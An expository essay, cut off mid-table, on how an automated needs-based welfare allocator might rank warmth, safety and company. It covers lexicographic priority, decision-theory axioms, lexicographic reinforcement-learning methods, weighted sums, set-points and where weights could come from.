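A single number can't reproduce strict priority when scores can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose warmth ranks above company, and a formula gives every combination of the two a number, with better combinations getting higher numbers. At any given level of warmth, full company must get a higher number than no company, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of warmth can't overlap, because a little more warmth beats any amount of company. Every gap contains at least one fraction,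 so each level of warmth would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the formula can't exist.

A designer might shrug at this, since computers store scores to a limited number of decimal places. The more practical difficulty comes from risk. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single utility number is enough to describe choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They used four axioms:

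- Completeness: given any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* is at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

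Someone's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Strict priority violates continuity. Let *p* be a winter in which Rosa has a warm flat and a weekly visitor, *q* a winter with the warm flat and no visitor, and *r* a winter in which she dies of cold. Continuity requires that, for some probability of death, a gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. Most people seem to accept trade-offs like this, since they cross busy roads to see their friends. But if survival has strict priority, any nonzero probability of death makes the gamble worse than *q*, while a zero probability makes it better than *q*, so no probability makes the two equal.

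In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if one drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms, expected utility still works, but each utility is a list of numbers, or vector, and vectors are compared lexicographically. The designer can rescale each entry, and add any multiple of a higher-ranked entry to a lower-ranked one, without changing any decisions. For example, adding some of the survival score to the company score makes no difference, because company matters only when survival is tied. So the vector contains no information about how much company a given amount of survival is worth.

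Hausner's theorem helps defenders of strict priority because it shows that the rule is coherent. An allocator that follows the rule never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But the theorem doesn't specify how many entries the vector has or what they stand for, so it doesn't support Maslow's order over the reverse.

Weights of 10,001 can also fail to reproduce strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Plan B has only a 10% chance of helping its extra person, and otherwise does no better than Plan A at the first level. The weighted sum now picks Plan A, because Plan B would need a chance of about 20% to make up for its losses on safety and belonging. Strict priority still picks Plan B, and would do so even if the chance were one in a billion. Larger weights would lower the break-even chance but never bring it to zero.

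### Safety First

An allocator makes a long run of decisions, and Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to that setting. They treat an outcome as a sequence of events and add an axiom they call Memorylessness: what has already happened doesn't affect the ranking of possible futures, except that some events are terminal and make everything afterwards irrelevant. The utility of an event *e* followed by a sequence *τ* is then

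$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

where *r*(*e*) is a vector of rewards for the event and Γ(*e*) is a matrix that does the job of a discount factor, setting how much the future counts. Memorylessness is a questionable assumption about needs. A month alone is probably worse for Tom after five years alone than after a busy summer, so the designer would have to build his history into the description of each event.

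They then consider the case of a single outcome so bad that nothing compensates for it, written *o*†. Their Safety First axiom is:

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \qquad \text{for all safe } p, q \text{ and every } \varepsilon > 0$$

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". Even if *p* is the best safe prospect and *q* the worst, *q* is better than *p* with any added chance of *o*†. Assuming that the ordinary axioms hold among safe outcomes, the allocator needs only two numbers for each option, the probability of avoiding *o*† and the expected utility if *o*† is avoided. It always chooses the option with the higher probability of avoiding *o*† and uses expected utility only to break ties. In a small example, an agent on a grid gives up a large reward on one side because the route on the other side is safer, but heads for the reward from a square where both routes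 are equally risky.

Some convenient features of ordinary reinforcement learning still hold without continuity. There is always a policy that involves no randomizing and is best from every starting point, which isn't guaranteed when a system maximizes one quantity subject to a limit on another. Learning algorithms for strict orders also exist, although Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is generally no straightforward way to write such an order as a single reward. The main limitation that Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge is that strict orders suit only goals that can't be traded off, and they accept that such cases may be less common in practice.

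### An allocator that can always make people a little safer

Suppose the allocator has £10 million and puts preventing deaths first. If it spends nothing, the expected number of deaths from cold this winter is eight. Each million it spends on boilers, insulation and checks halves that number.

| Spent on preventing deaths | Expected deaths | Cost per death prevented by the last million |
|---|---|---|
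| £0 | 8 | |
| £1 million | 4 | £250,000 |
| £5 million | 0.25 | £4 million |
| £10 million | about 0.008 | £128 million |

Under strict priority, the allocator spends all £10 million this way. It would do the same with £100 million, because the expected number of deaths never reaches zero. Tom would get a visitor only if visits prevented deaths at least as cheaply as another round of boiler checks. If the visitor might give him flu, the allocator would have to weigh that risk against the medical benefit of the visit and ignore whether he enjoyed the company.

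Lower-priority needs, such as safety and company, can affect the allocator's choice only when two options carry exactly the same estimated risk to life. This will rarely happen, because the estimates will almost always differ in some decimal place. Many of those differences will be forecasting errors, and thousands of people could lose their safety or company because of them.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories with this structure risk being irrelevant to decisions, being absurdly demanding, or generating paradoxes. The £10 million budget shows how they become demanding. Giving priority only to preventing *certain* deaths could avoid that, but deaths are hardly ever certain when an allocator has to decide, so the priority would almost never apply.

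A natural compromise is to ignore any risk below some cut-off, say one in a million, but then the allocator's decision can depend on whether it considers risks one at a time or together. Suppose a cheaper boiler adds a 0.9-in-a-million risk of a death to each of 10,000 flats. The allocator could ignore the risk in every flat, even though together they add an almost 1% chance that somebody dies. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) describes a similar problem in chemical regulation, where a precautionary rule may allow each chemical in a set on its own but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact.

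Stefánsson mainly criticizes a proposal by Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel, who interpret the precautionary principle as a two-part rule much like Safety First: minimize the chance of catastrophe, then maximize ordinary utility. Stefánsson applies this rule to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before its 2008 test run, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong, but he doubts that anyone could justifiably be 100% sure. Under the two-part rule, that remaining doubt would have been enough reason to cancel the experiment, whatever its benefits.

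An allocator with this objective would also be easy to manipulate. Anyone who could slightly raise its estimate of a risk to life could redirect money from every lower need at once. A boiler company, for example, might do this with an alarming report.

### A series of slightly smaller harms

Strict priority faces a problem even without risk, because harms differ in severity by small degrees. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) sets out the problem using two definitions. One good is *strongly superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other. These definitions concern goods, but Knutsson, in an introduction to the subject, also applies the idea to bads. In what follows, the goods are cases of sparing somebody a harm.

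Spending a winter in a flat at 5 degrees is dangerous, while spending one at 17.9 degrees is slightly chilly. Someone who wants strict priority for serious needs will say that sparing enough people the first winter is better than sparing any number of people the second. This relation is called weak superiority. The two winters can be linked by a series in which each flat is a tenth of a degree warmer than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if every pair of options is comparable and the ranking is transitive, weak superiority must also hold between two neighbours in the series. So at some temperature, say 9.3 degrees, sparing enough people that winter is better than sparing any number of people a winter at 9.4.

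To prove this, take a grave harm, a middling one and a slight one, and suppose that sparing *m* people the grave harm beats sparing any number the slight one. If sparing some number of people the grave harm also beats sparing any number the middling one, there is a break between grave and middling. If not, then for some number *n*, sparing *n* people the middling harm is at least as good as sparing *m* people the grave one. Sparing those *n* people the middling harm therefore also beats sparing any number the slight one, so there is a break between middling and slight. Repeating this with harms in between narrows the break to two neighbouring harms.

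One response is to deny that a break has to be dramatic. A numerical example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can be adapted to these three harms. Sparing one person is worth 5, 3 or 2, depending on the harm, and each further person spared the same harm adds half as much as the one before.

| Harm | Value of sparing one person | Limit for any number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | 5 | 10 |
| Middling | 3 | 6 |
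| Slight | 2 | 4 |

Sparing one person the grave harm is worth 5, which is more than sparing any number of people the slight harm, because the value of the latter never exceeds 4. Neither step between adjacent harms has this strict priority, since sparing three people the middling harm is worth 5.25, more than sparing one the grave harm, and sparing three the slight harm is worth 3.5, more than sparing one the middling harm. Each step still has weak superiority. For example, sparing two people the grave harm is worth 7.5, which is above the limit of 6 for the middling harm.

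This shows that such a ranking is possible, but it would have a serious drawback for a public fund. The tenth person spared a freezing winter would count for 1/512 as much as the first, despite being just as cold.

A fund that wants to count people equally will probably accept what philosophers call Weak Independence, which says that if one item is at least as good as another, swapping it in never makes a larger package worse. Karsten Klint Jensen had shown that a stronger version of this condition makes the distinction between weak and strong superiority collapse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that the milder version is enough. Suppose that sparing 50 people the middling harm is at least as good as sparing one person the grave harm. If we replace 100 grave cases one at a time, each with 50 middling ones,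 Weak Independence implies that sparing 5,000 people the middling harm is at least as good as sparing 100 people the grave one. The same reasoning works for any number of grave cases, so if one can be outweighed, any number can be.

The break in the series then becomes much harder to accept. At some point, sparing *one* person a winter at 9.3 degrees must be better than sparing a million people a winter at 9.4. An objective that adds up people within each level, as in the plans for 10,000 people, implies such a break if it covers the whole series and gives the first winter strict priority over the last.

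Stefánsson argues that the problem gets worse if the boundary of serious harm is vague, like the boundary of baldness, and no particular tenth of a degree marks it. Suppose the allocator can lower everybody's heating by a tenth of a degree and spend the savings on company. If a tenth of a degree never turns an acceptable temperature into a serious harm, each cut is worth making for enough company. But after enough cuts everyone is living at 5 degrees, and under the rule no amount of company could justify that. The allocator should then restore the original heating, and it could start cutting again. Treating the borderline cuts as neither required nor forbidden still permits this cycle, and forbidding both options whenever the case is unclear leaves the allocator unable to do anything.

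Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that people may either give up superiority in a given domain or accept that superiority doesn't require a radical difference in value. They find breaks hard to believe for pleasures that vary slightly in intensity, but easier to accept on some objective list theories of welfare. Needs don't fit neatly into either case, because they belong with objective lists but an allocator would measure many of them on continuous scales such as degrees and calories.

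Death is the best candidate for a natural break. Stefánsson grants that human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, and one person's death could likewise differ in kind from a narrow escape. That would support putting survival first, but not all physiological needs. Even then, an allocator mostly deals with chances of death, which come in degrees.

### What can be said for strict priority

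Strict priority is attractive mainly because it never trades lives for small comforts, however many people receive them. A weighted sum always makes that trade once the number of small comforts is large enough. Suppose preventing a death counts for a million points and saving someone a minute on hold counts for one. In a country of 60 million people, an allocator using these weights would let 59 people die to save everyone else a minute on hold. Giving lives a larger weight only raises the number of minutes required. This flaw is more worrying in a capable system that searches for every way to raise its score than in an official who would never think of such a trade.

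*Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) gives the most careful recent version of the rule, calling it "a Maslowian version of Bentham's utilitarian theory", after Jeremy Bentham, who wanted society to maximize total happiness. Its social planner adds up welfare within each level and compares the levels lexicographically, starting with the most basic. In the paper's example, giving medicine to sick people may justify somewhat worse nutrition for others, because health and nutrition are on the same level, but providing art classes never can. This rule is more flexible than always favouring the worst-off person, which would forbid cutting the poorest person's rice from 400 grams a day to 390 even if the cut fed millions.

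The planner doesn't start with a list of levels. Two conditions that people might be in count as comparable if enough people in either one would be at least as good as a single person in the other, and the levels emerge from these comparisons. Rusonik and colleagues prove that a planner ranks populations in this way if and only if four axioms hold:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- Adding the same people to both sides doesn't change which side is better.
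- Having some people is never worse than having none.
- Any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any other, provided that all the conditions involved are comparable.

This gives strict priority a respectable foundation, but it doesn't solve the series problem. Under these axioms, if each condition in a series is comparable with the next, the first is comparable with the last. So if a planner can always trade a winter at one temperature for enough winters a tenth of a degree warmer, all the winters in the series belong to the same priority level. To keep art classes below food, the planner must refuse a trade somewhere along any series that connects them, and the axioms don't determine where.

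Another defence of strict priority is that an allocator could easily fake its scores for the higher needs. Under a weighted sum, it could hire actors to befriend people and use the inflated friendship score to offset a cut in food. Strict priority would prevent this. That seems a good reason for caution about trade-offs between levels, even for someone who thinks friendship matters as much as food. But the argument depends on sound measures of the basic needs, because an allocator that can fake those can justify any loss in the higher needs.

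Stefánsson also reports a practical defence by Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, who argue that in some emergencies nobody knows the probabilities or values well enough for an ordinary calculation, and a simple rule of avoiding catastrophe first may produce better results than a precise rule with made-up numbers. Stefánsson accepts that this may justify using the simple rule despite its theoretical faults. The defence would cover a cold snap in which the allocator has an hour to decide whom to visit, but it is less convincing for an annual budget, when there is time to estimate what the tenth million pounds achieves.

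*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* defends the view that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a life. It argues that orthodox expected utility theory itself answers critics who think risk is fatal to this view.

Intuitions about value support superiority in some cases, but many of the standard examples give priority to higher needs, not to the basic needs that Maslow puts first. Derek Parfit claimed that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity barely worth living, with nothing good in it except muzak and potatoes. James Griffin thought that fifty years with good relationships, an appreciation of beauty and a chance to accomplish something outrank any number of years at a level just worth living. In both cases the superior goods are near the top of Maslow's hierarchy, and the inferior life is one in which a person does little more than survive.

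A large but finite priority for lives keeps much of the protection that strict priority gives them. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* considers views on which a finite amount of mild suffering would be as bad as extreme suffering, but that amount is larger than is physically possible. Such views have the same practical results as strict priority when outcomes are certain. For the fund with 10,000 clients, weights of 10,001 are enough to produce those results, and they also let the allocator stop buying boiler checks once the remaining risk is small enough. How small depends on the weights. Many different weights would protect lives equally well when outcomes are certain, so the designer has to decide how much risk of death to accept for the sake of safety and company.

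## Thresholds, tolerances and weights: ways to relax the order

An allocator that learns from experience has only estimates to compare, so under strict priority a small error can override every lower need. Plan B beat Plan A at the first level by one person in 10,000. If the estimates could be wrong by five people either way, chance would largely decide between the plans.

Computer scientists have several ways around this. Each lets the lower-ranked needs count by adding a number that the designer must choose. A third plan helps show what these numbers do.

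| People with the need met, out of 10,000 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 9,990 | 9,991 | 9,899 |
| Safety | 8,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Belonging | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Plan C makes everybody safe and gives everybody company, but it leaves 91 more people than Plan A without enough food, warmth or something else their bodies need, so strict priority ranks it last.

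### Tolerances

A tolerance is the loss in a higher-ranked objective that a rule accepts for the sake of lower-ranked ones. Skalse and colleagues build one into Q-learning, a standard method in which a system keeps a running estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Their version keeps a separate estimate for each objective. To choose an action, the system follows these steps:

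1. List every available action.
2. Find the best estimate for the top objective, and drop every action that falls short of it by more than the tolerance.
3. Do the same for the next objective, using only the actions that are left, and continue down the order.
4. Choose at random among the actions that remain.

If τ is the tolerance and Δ with subscript *i* − 1 is the set of actions left after the higher objectives, the set left after objective *i* is

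$$\Delta_i = \{\,a \in \Delta_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\,\}$$

The designer supplies a reward for each need, a priority order for the needs, and a tolerance, and the system learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Skalse and colleagues prove that the system eventually learns the strict-priority policy if it keeps trying every action in every situation, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions, and some other conditions hold. A tolerance that small only allows for estimation errors, and in general nobody can know in advance how small it has to be.

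A larger tolerance allows real trade-offs but weakens the guarantee. The long-run loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 100 times the tolerance, because the system can give up a little of that objective at every step. The same limit applies to the second objective, but Skalse and colleagues prove none for the third or below, which would leave three of Maslow's five levels without a limit.

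Kyle Wray and colleagues introduced a similar idea, called slack, in 2015. The designer states how far each objective may fall below its best achievable level. Their method is for planning, where the system already has a model of how its actions change the world. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a journey that may take at most 20% longer than the fastest one possible. They report that Wray's method provably works with appropriately chosen slacks, but that these are generally too tight to express what a user wants. Later researchers found the method could still be useful with looser slacks, though without the guarantee.

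A tolerance also lets a designer go back to a single reward. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) gives each higher-ranked task a set of permitted actions, those close enough to the best for that task. It then leaves the lowest task's score unchanged for permitted actions and lowers it to minus infinity for forbidden ones. This is consistent with the proof that no single number can represent strict priority, because the tolerance has already reduced each higher task to a yes or a no. In simulated robot-control tasks, the method kept to the priorities, while the methods it was compared with traded tasks off against one another.

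With a tolerance of 10 people at the first level, Plans A and B both remain eligible, and A is chosen because it is better on safety. With a tolerance of 100, C is also eligible and is chosen instead. The choice switches from A to C at a tolerance of 92 people, the gap between B and C.

The choice can also depend on a plan that nobody wants. Suppose the tolerance is 100 and the city is choosing between A and C. C is only 91 people behind A at the first level, so it wins. Then someone proposes Plan D, which meets everyone's physiological needs but leaves everyone unsafe and alone. The best first-level score rises to 10,000, C falls 101 people short of it, and the allocator picks A. Anyone who disliked Plan C could therefore block it by proposing a plan like D. Comparing plans two at a time is worse, because D beats C, C beats A, and A beats D. Hausner's theorem showed that strict priority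 is at least coherent, but adding a tolerance can make the choices incoherent.

### Thresholds

The designer sets a threshold for what counts as enough, regardless of the best achievable level. In Tercan and Prabhu's version of the journey, the traveller has to arrive within 30 minutes. The allocator replaces any score above the threshold with the threshold, then compares the results in strict order. The lowest-ranked objective has no threshold, so there is always something left to improve.

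If the first-level threshold is 0.99, or 9,900 people, Plans A and B both pass it and count as equal at that level. A then wins on safety, which reverses the choice under strict priority. Plan C misses the threshold by one person, and because the rule is still strict below the threshold, C loses to A even though it would make 2,000 more people safe and give 3,000 more people company. C would win if it helped one more person at the first level.

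Just above the threshold, the rule has the opposite fault. If the safety threshold were higher than 8,001 people, a plan that met 9,900 people's physiological needs and made 8,001 people safe would beat Plan A. It would leave 90 more people cold or hungry to make one more person safe.

Thresholds also cause trouble for learning. Q-learning depends on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

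$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here *R* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The equation breaks a long problem into single steps by setting the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. This works for an ordinary sum of rewards because the rewards a system has already received don't change which future is best.

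With a threshold on the total, the best action in January can depend on what happened in December. Suppose Rosa needs 40 warm nights over the two months, and extra nights don't count. In January the fund can buy her either 20 warm nights or 10 warm nights and four visits. If she had 30 warm nights in December, both options reach 40, and the one with visits is better. If she had only 20, choosing the visits would leave her 10 nights short. Her January situation and options are the same in both cases, but the best action differs, so "January" has no single value to put into the equation.

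One fix, which Tercan and Prabhu suggest as a direction for research, is to include the running totals in the description of the situation. The computation required grows quickly, because tracking four needs at ten levels each multiplies the number of situations by 10,000.

Tercan and Prabhu show how badly the usual learning methods can fail without such a repair. In a small maze, an agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad square, while a four-step detour avoids it. The goal gives a reward of, say, 100, and discounting lowers its value the further away the agent is. With a threshold of 100, only the last step qualifies, so the agent heads straight for the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason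 ever to arrive.

Tolerances fail in the same maze. If γ is 0.99, the tolerance has to be at least 1.97 to allow the detour, but below 1 to make the agent take the final step to the goal instead of waiting beside it. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, and designers normally set it close to 1. Similarly, an allocator that is allowed to put off Rosa's new boiler by a week to pay for company could do so again the following week, and she may never get the boiler.

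Their own algorithm avoids the Bellman equation by adjusting the policy directly. At each stage it finds the most important objective still below its threshold and works out which change to the policy would improve it fastest. It then alters the direction of that change, with a safety margin, so that no higher-ranked objective gets worse. If no such direction exists, it stops. In a maze where avoiding bad squares came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of attempts. In one where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 did. This improves on methods that fail completely, but the mazes are tiny, and a city could hardly use a training method that failed in 6 of 10 runs on one of them.

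### Fixed limits

Constrained optimization maximizes one objective while keeping the others within limits. A designer could, for example, maximize safety and belonging provided that at least 9,900 people have their physiological needs met. The main weakness is that every plan may violate the limits. In a bad winter, perhaps no plan reaches 9,900, and the method then doesn't identify the plan that comes closest.

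A priority order helps here. Tercan and Prabhu point out that one can add the limits one at a time, most important first, and stop when they can no longer all be met. With five needs, this takes at most five rounds.

Skalse and colleagues also have a method that sets the limits as it goes. It improves the first objective as far as it can, records the level reached, and then improves the second while keeping the first within a small tolerance of that level. For two objectives, it works with the quantity

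$$L = K_2 + \lambda\,(K_1 - k_1 + \tau)$$

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ measure performance on the two objectives, *k*₁ is the recorded level and λ is a price on falling short. The algorithm raises λ while performance is below the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while performance is above. The designer doesn't have to know in advance what level of safety is possible, which is a real advantage for a new kind of service.

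Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic methods with constrained ones in three simulated tasks, and two of the results should make a designer cautious. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of the lexicographic methods was the safest but never earned any reward. In another task, a car had to cross a busy junction. All the methods crashed about as often as a car acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. An allocator that failed this way would arrange visits when it couldn't work out how to keep people fed, though it probably ought to call for help. The methods also don't guarantee safety while the system is still learning.

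With the limit at 9,900, the allocator picks Plan A, because C is one person short. But limits of this kind usually apply to *expected* results, and an allocator that may choose at random can do better by adopting C with a probability of 90/91 and A otherwise, which meets the physiological needs of exactly 9,900 people on average. The designer chose only the limit, but it then implies a weight λ of about 55, so one person's physiological needs count as much as the safety or company of 55 people.

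A softer limit would remove the sharp cutoff. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that a system should be able to trade off many safety objectives up to a point, with a weight that grows exponentially with the shortfall. Missing the limit by one person would then incur a small penalty, and missing it by 500 would incur a very large one. Somebody would still have to decide how fast the penalty should grow.

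### Weighted sums

The designer can also set the weights openly. Give safety and belonging a weight of 1 each and physiological needs a weight of *w*, and add up the shares of people whose needs each plan meets. Plan B gains 0.0001 on physiological needs compared with A and loses 0.2 on safety and 0.4 on belonging, so it wins only if 0.0001*w* is more than 0.6. Similar sums for Plan C give the following results:

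| Weight on physiological needs | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below about 55 | C |
| From about 55 to 6,000 | A |
| Above 6,000 | B |

A weighted sum doesn't change abruptly at 9,900 people, and adding Plan D to the list can't make the allocator switch between the other plans. It also works with any ordinary learning algorithm. For these reasons it is the usual choice, but it has two technical weaknesses.

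One problem is that a weight means nothing without a unit. Rietz and colleagues warn that a low-priority task can dominate a high-priority one if its rewards are numerically large enough. Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.7 and company a weight of 0.3, but the allocator measures warmth in degrees and company in minutes. Heating Rosa's flat by 10 degrees then scores 7 points, and an hour's visit scores 18. Putting every need on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how much company counts as 1. Tercan and Prabhu say that setting weights usually takes "significant domain knowledge", and that it is easiest when all the objectives have a natural common measure, such as money.

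The other weakness is that some compromises never score highest, whatever the weights. Suppose the fund can offer Rosa full warmth and no company, full company and no warmth, or 0.45 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 0.45, while one of the extremes scores at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 on warmth would select the compromise, since it has enough warmth and more company than the full-warmth option.

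Diminishing returns are another way to favour balance. If the allocator takes the square root of each score before adding them with equal weights, the compromise gets the highest total by a wide margin. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from a related idea, loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In both cases, the shape of the curve determines how strongly the allocator favours balance, so a logarithm would favour it to a different degree than a square root.

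### Set-points

For some needs, too much is as bad as too little. A set-point objective has a target and penalizes departures from it in both directions, as the body does with its own temperature. Biologists call this homeostasis. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, the penalty for a level *H* with a target *H*\* is

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 10\,|H - H^*| & \text{if } |H - H^*| > 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

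For Rosa's flat, the target might be 20 degrees, with no penalty between 18 and 22. The allocator then gains nothing by heating the flat to 30, and a surplus of heat can't make up for a lack of company. But this formula treats 15 and 25 degrees as equally bad, which is probably wrong for a frail person in winter. The designer would have to choose the target, the width of the band and a separate penalty for each side. Set-points also suit the bottom of Maslow's hierarchy better than the top, because it is hard to say what too much self-respect would be.

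Language models and learning agents have done poorly with objectives of this kind. Pihlakas tested several agents on a small grid where an agent had to eat without overeating, and in a harder version had to manage drink as well. These are average scores, with different layouts for training and testing:

| Agent | Collect food without limit | Keep food in range | Keep food and drink in range |
|---|---|---|---|
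| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Trained agent (a version of Q-learning) | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |

The trained agent and the language model were excellent at collecting food but no better than chance at stopping. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. The language model had only one trial on each task, so its scores are rough.

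Pihlakas and Kuriakose then removed the map and gave two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only the numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume and received the resulting levels and rewards. With one target, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent targets, they often managed well for a while and then began raising one level without stopping. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second resource by about five units at a time and finished 10,978 above a target of 100. The formula penalized this by nearly 110,000 points on the last step alone, while consumption had never earned the model more than a few hundred points in a step. Because the behavior lowered the only score the model had, it wasn't exploiting a flaw in the objective.

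In another task, the two objectives had diminishing returns, so a balanced policy was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly, then from the eleventh step gave all its effort to one objective, which ended at 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. Telling the models to balance the objectives helped but didn't prevent such failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesize that the models may copy their own recent actions or fall back on maximizing when unsure.

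They ran each model ten times per task but don't report overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common the worst cases are. Both models are small and date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. Still, the results show that a system can go wrong even when its objective is right, and that short tests can miss this.

Set-points give odd results when the allocator applies them to whole populations. Suppose it aims to meet every need for all 10,000 people and penalizes the square of each shortfall, a common way to make large shortfalls count more. Plan C wins unless physiological needs have about 1,300 times the weight of the others, and B beats A only when that ratio reaches about 2.7 million. This happens because squaring makes small shortfalls count for almost nothing. That is reasonable for a shortfall of half a degree in Rosa's flat, but not for ten people without food, who are just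 as hungry when the other 9,990 have eaten. A set-point is therefore suitable for measuring one person's need, but the designer has to find another way to combine needs across people.

### Where the numbers could come from

A designer can use a theory of needs to put warmth on the list, and perhaps to rank it first, but the theory doesn't determine whether the tolerance should be 10 people or 100, or whether the weight should be 50 or 5,000. Plans A, B and C show that the outcome can depend on these numbers. A designer could look for suitable values in at least three places.

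Experts are the best source for some of these numbers. Doctors can estimate how quickly the risk of illness rises as a flat gets colder, which would help set a target temperature and a penalty for missing it. They can't tell from medical evidence how many lonely people matter as much as one cold person. Comparing the two by risk of death assumes that loneliness matters only insofar as it kills people. If doctors instead judge more broadly whose life is going worse, they are relying on their own values, and the designer is assuming that those values should count for more than other people's.

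Surveys would include everybody else. Health economists already ask people how many years of life they would give up to be free of an illness, and a city could ask how many people would have to gain company to justify leaving one person cold. This assumes that people have a stable rate of exchange in mind and haven't adapted to hardship. The emigrant torn between freedom and security may not have such a rate. Surveys also bring back some of the preference-based approach, although asking people about general priorities seems less risky than inferring each person's needs from their requests.

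The designer also has to choose how to combine the respondents' answers, and that choice can determine which plan the system selects. Suppose half the respondents give physiological needs a weight of 10 and the other half give them 200. The ordinary average is 105, so the system would select Plan A. The geometric mean, which many analysts prefer for ratios, is about 45, so the system would select Plan C.

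Public deliberation gives people time to hear evidence and argue before they answer. It assumes that the people in the room can speak for those who aren't, and that discussion improves their judgement more than it favours confident speakers. Housebound people like Tom are easy to leave out. A panel could, however, compare whole plans instead of setting abstract weights. If its members prefer A to both B and C, their choice implies that the weight lies between about 55 and 6,000, and further examples could narrow the range.

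Oregon tried to combine all three sources around 1990, when it ranked medical treatments for its public health insurance. It used a telephone survey, public meetings and doctors' estimates of how well treatments worked. A formula that compared benefit with cost produced a first list that ranked capping a tooth just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. The commission abandoned the formula and relied much more on its own judgement. The method may have been at fault, since the formula let a low price make up for a small benefit. The episode also suggests that people may recognize a bad result more reliably than they can state the weights that would prevent it.

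An allocator may not need an exact weight for every decision. Plan A is best at any weight from about 55 to 6,000, so people who disagree by a factor of 100 can still agree to adopt it. The designer could give the allocator a range of acceptable weights and let it act alone only when the same option is best at every weight in the range. It would pass the other cases to a person, who would have to make the trade-off without a formula. A wide range would send many cases to that person, but narrowing it would again require the designer to justify a particular weight.

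## Dividing scarce resources between people in need

Suppose a city has agreed how much needs such as warmth, safety and company should count. Its allocator still can't work out how to divide food between two hungry people, because these weights don't determine whose need comes first. Karl Marx's slogan "to each according to his needs" doesn't solve this problem, because Marx thought a society could follow it only after overcoming scarcity, when there would be enough for everyone to get what they lack.

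In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people, called Ana and Ben here, don't have enough to eat. Ana lacks 1,000 kilocalories (kcal) a day and Ben lacks 500, but only 600 are available.

### Four ways to share 600 kcal

At least four principles could claim to be distribution according to need:

- Proportional shares: someone who lacks twice as much gets twice as much.
- Equal gaps: the food goes wherever it will leave both people equally short.
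- Least unmet need: the food goes wherever it will make the total shortfall smallest.
- Weighted priority: the allocator multiplies each person's gain by a weight for how needy that person is, then makes the total as large as possible. Here Ana has a weight of 2 and Ben a weight of 1.

The right-hand columns of the table show what changes if Ana has an illness and absorbs only half of what she eats. Ana's figure comes first in each pair.

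| Principle | Shares | Gaps left | Shares if Ana absorbs half | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 400, 200 | 600, 300 | 400, 200 | 800, 300 |
| Equal gaps | 550, 50 | 450, 450 | 600, 0 | 700, 500 |
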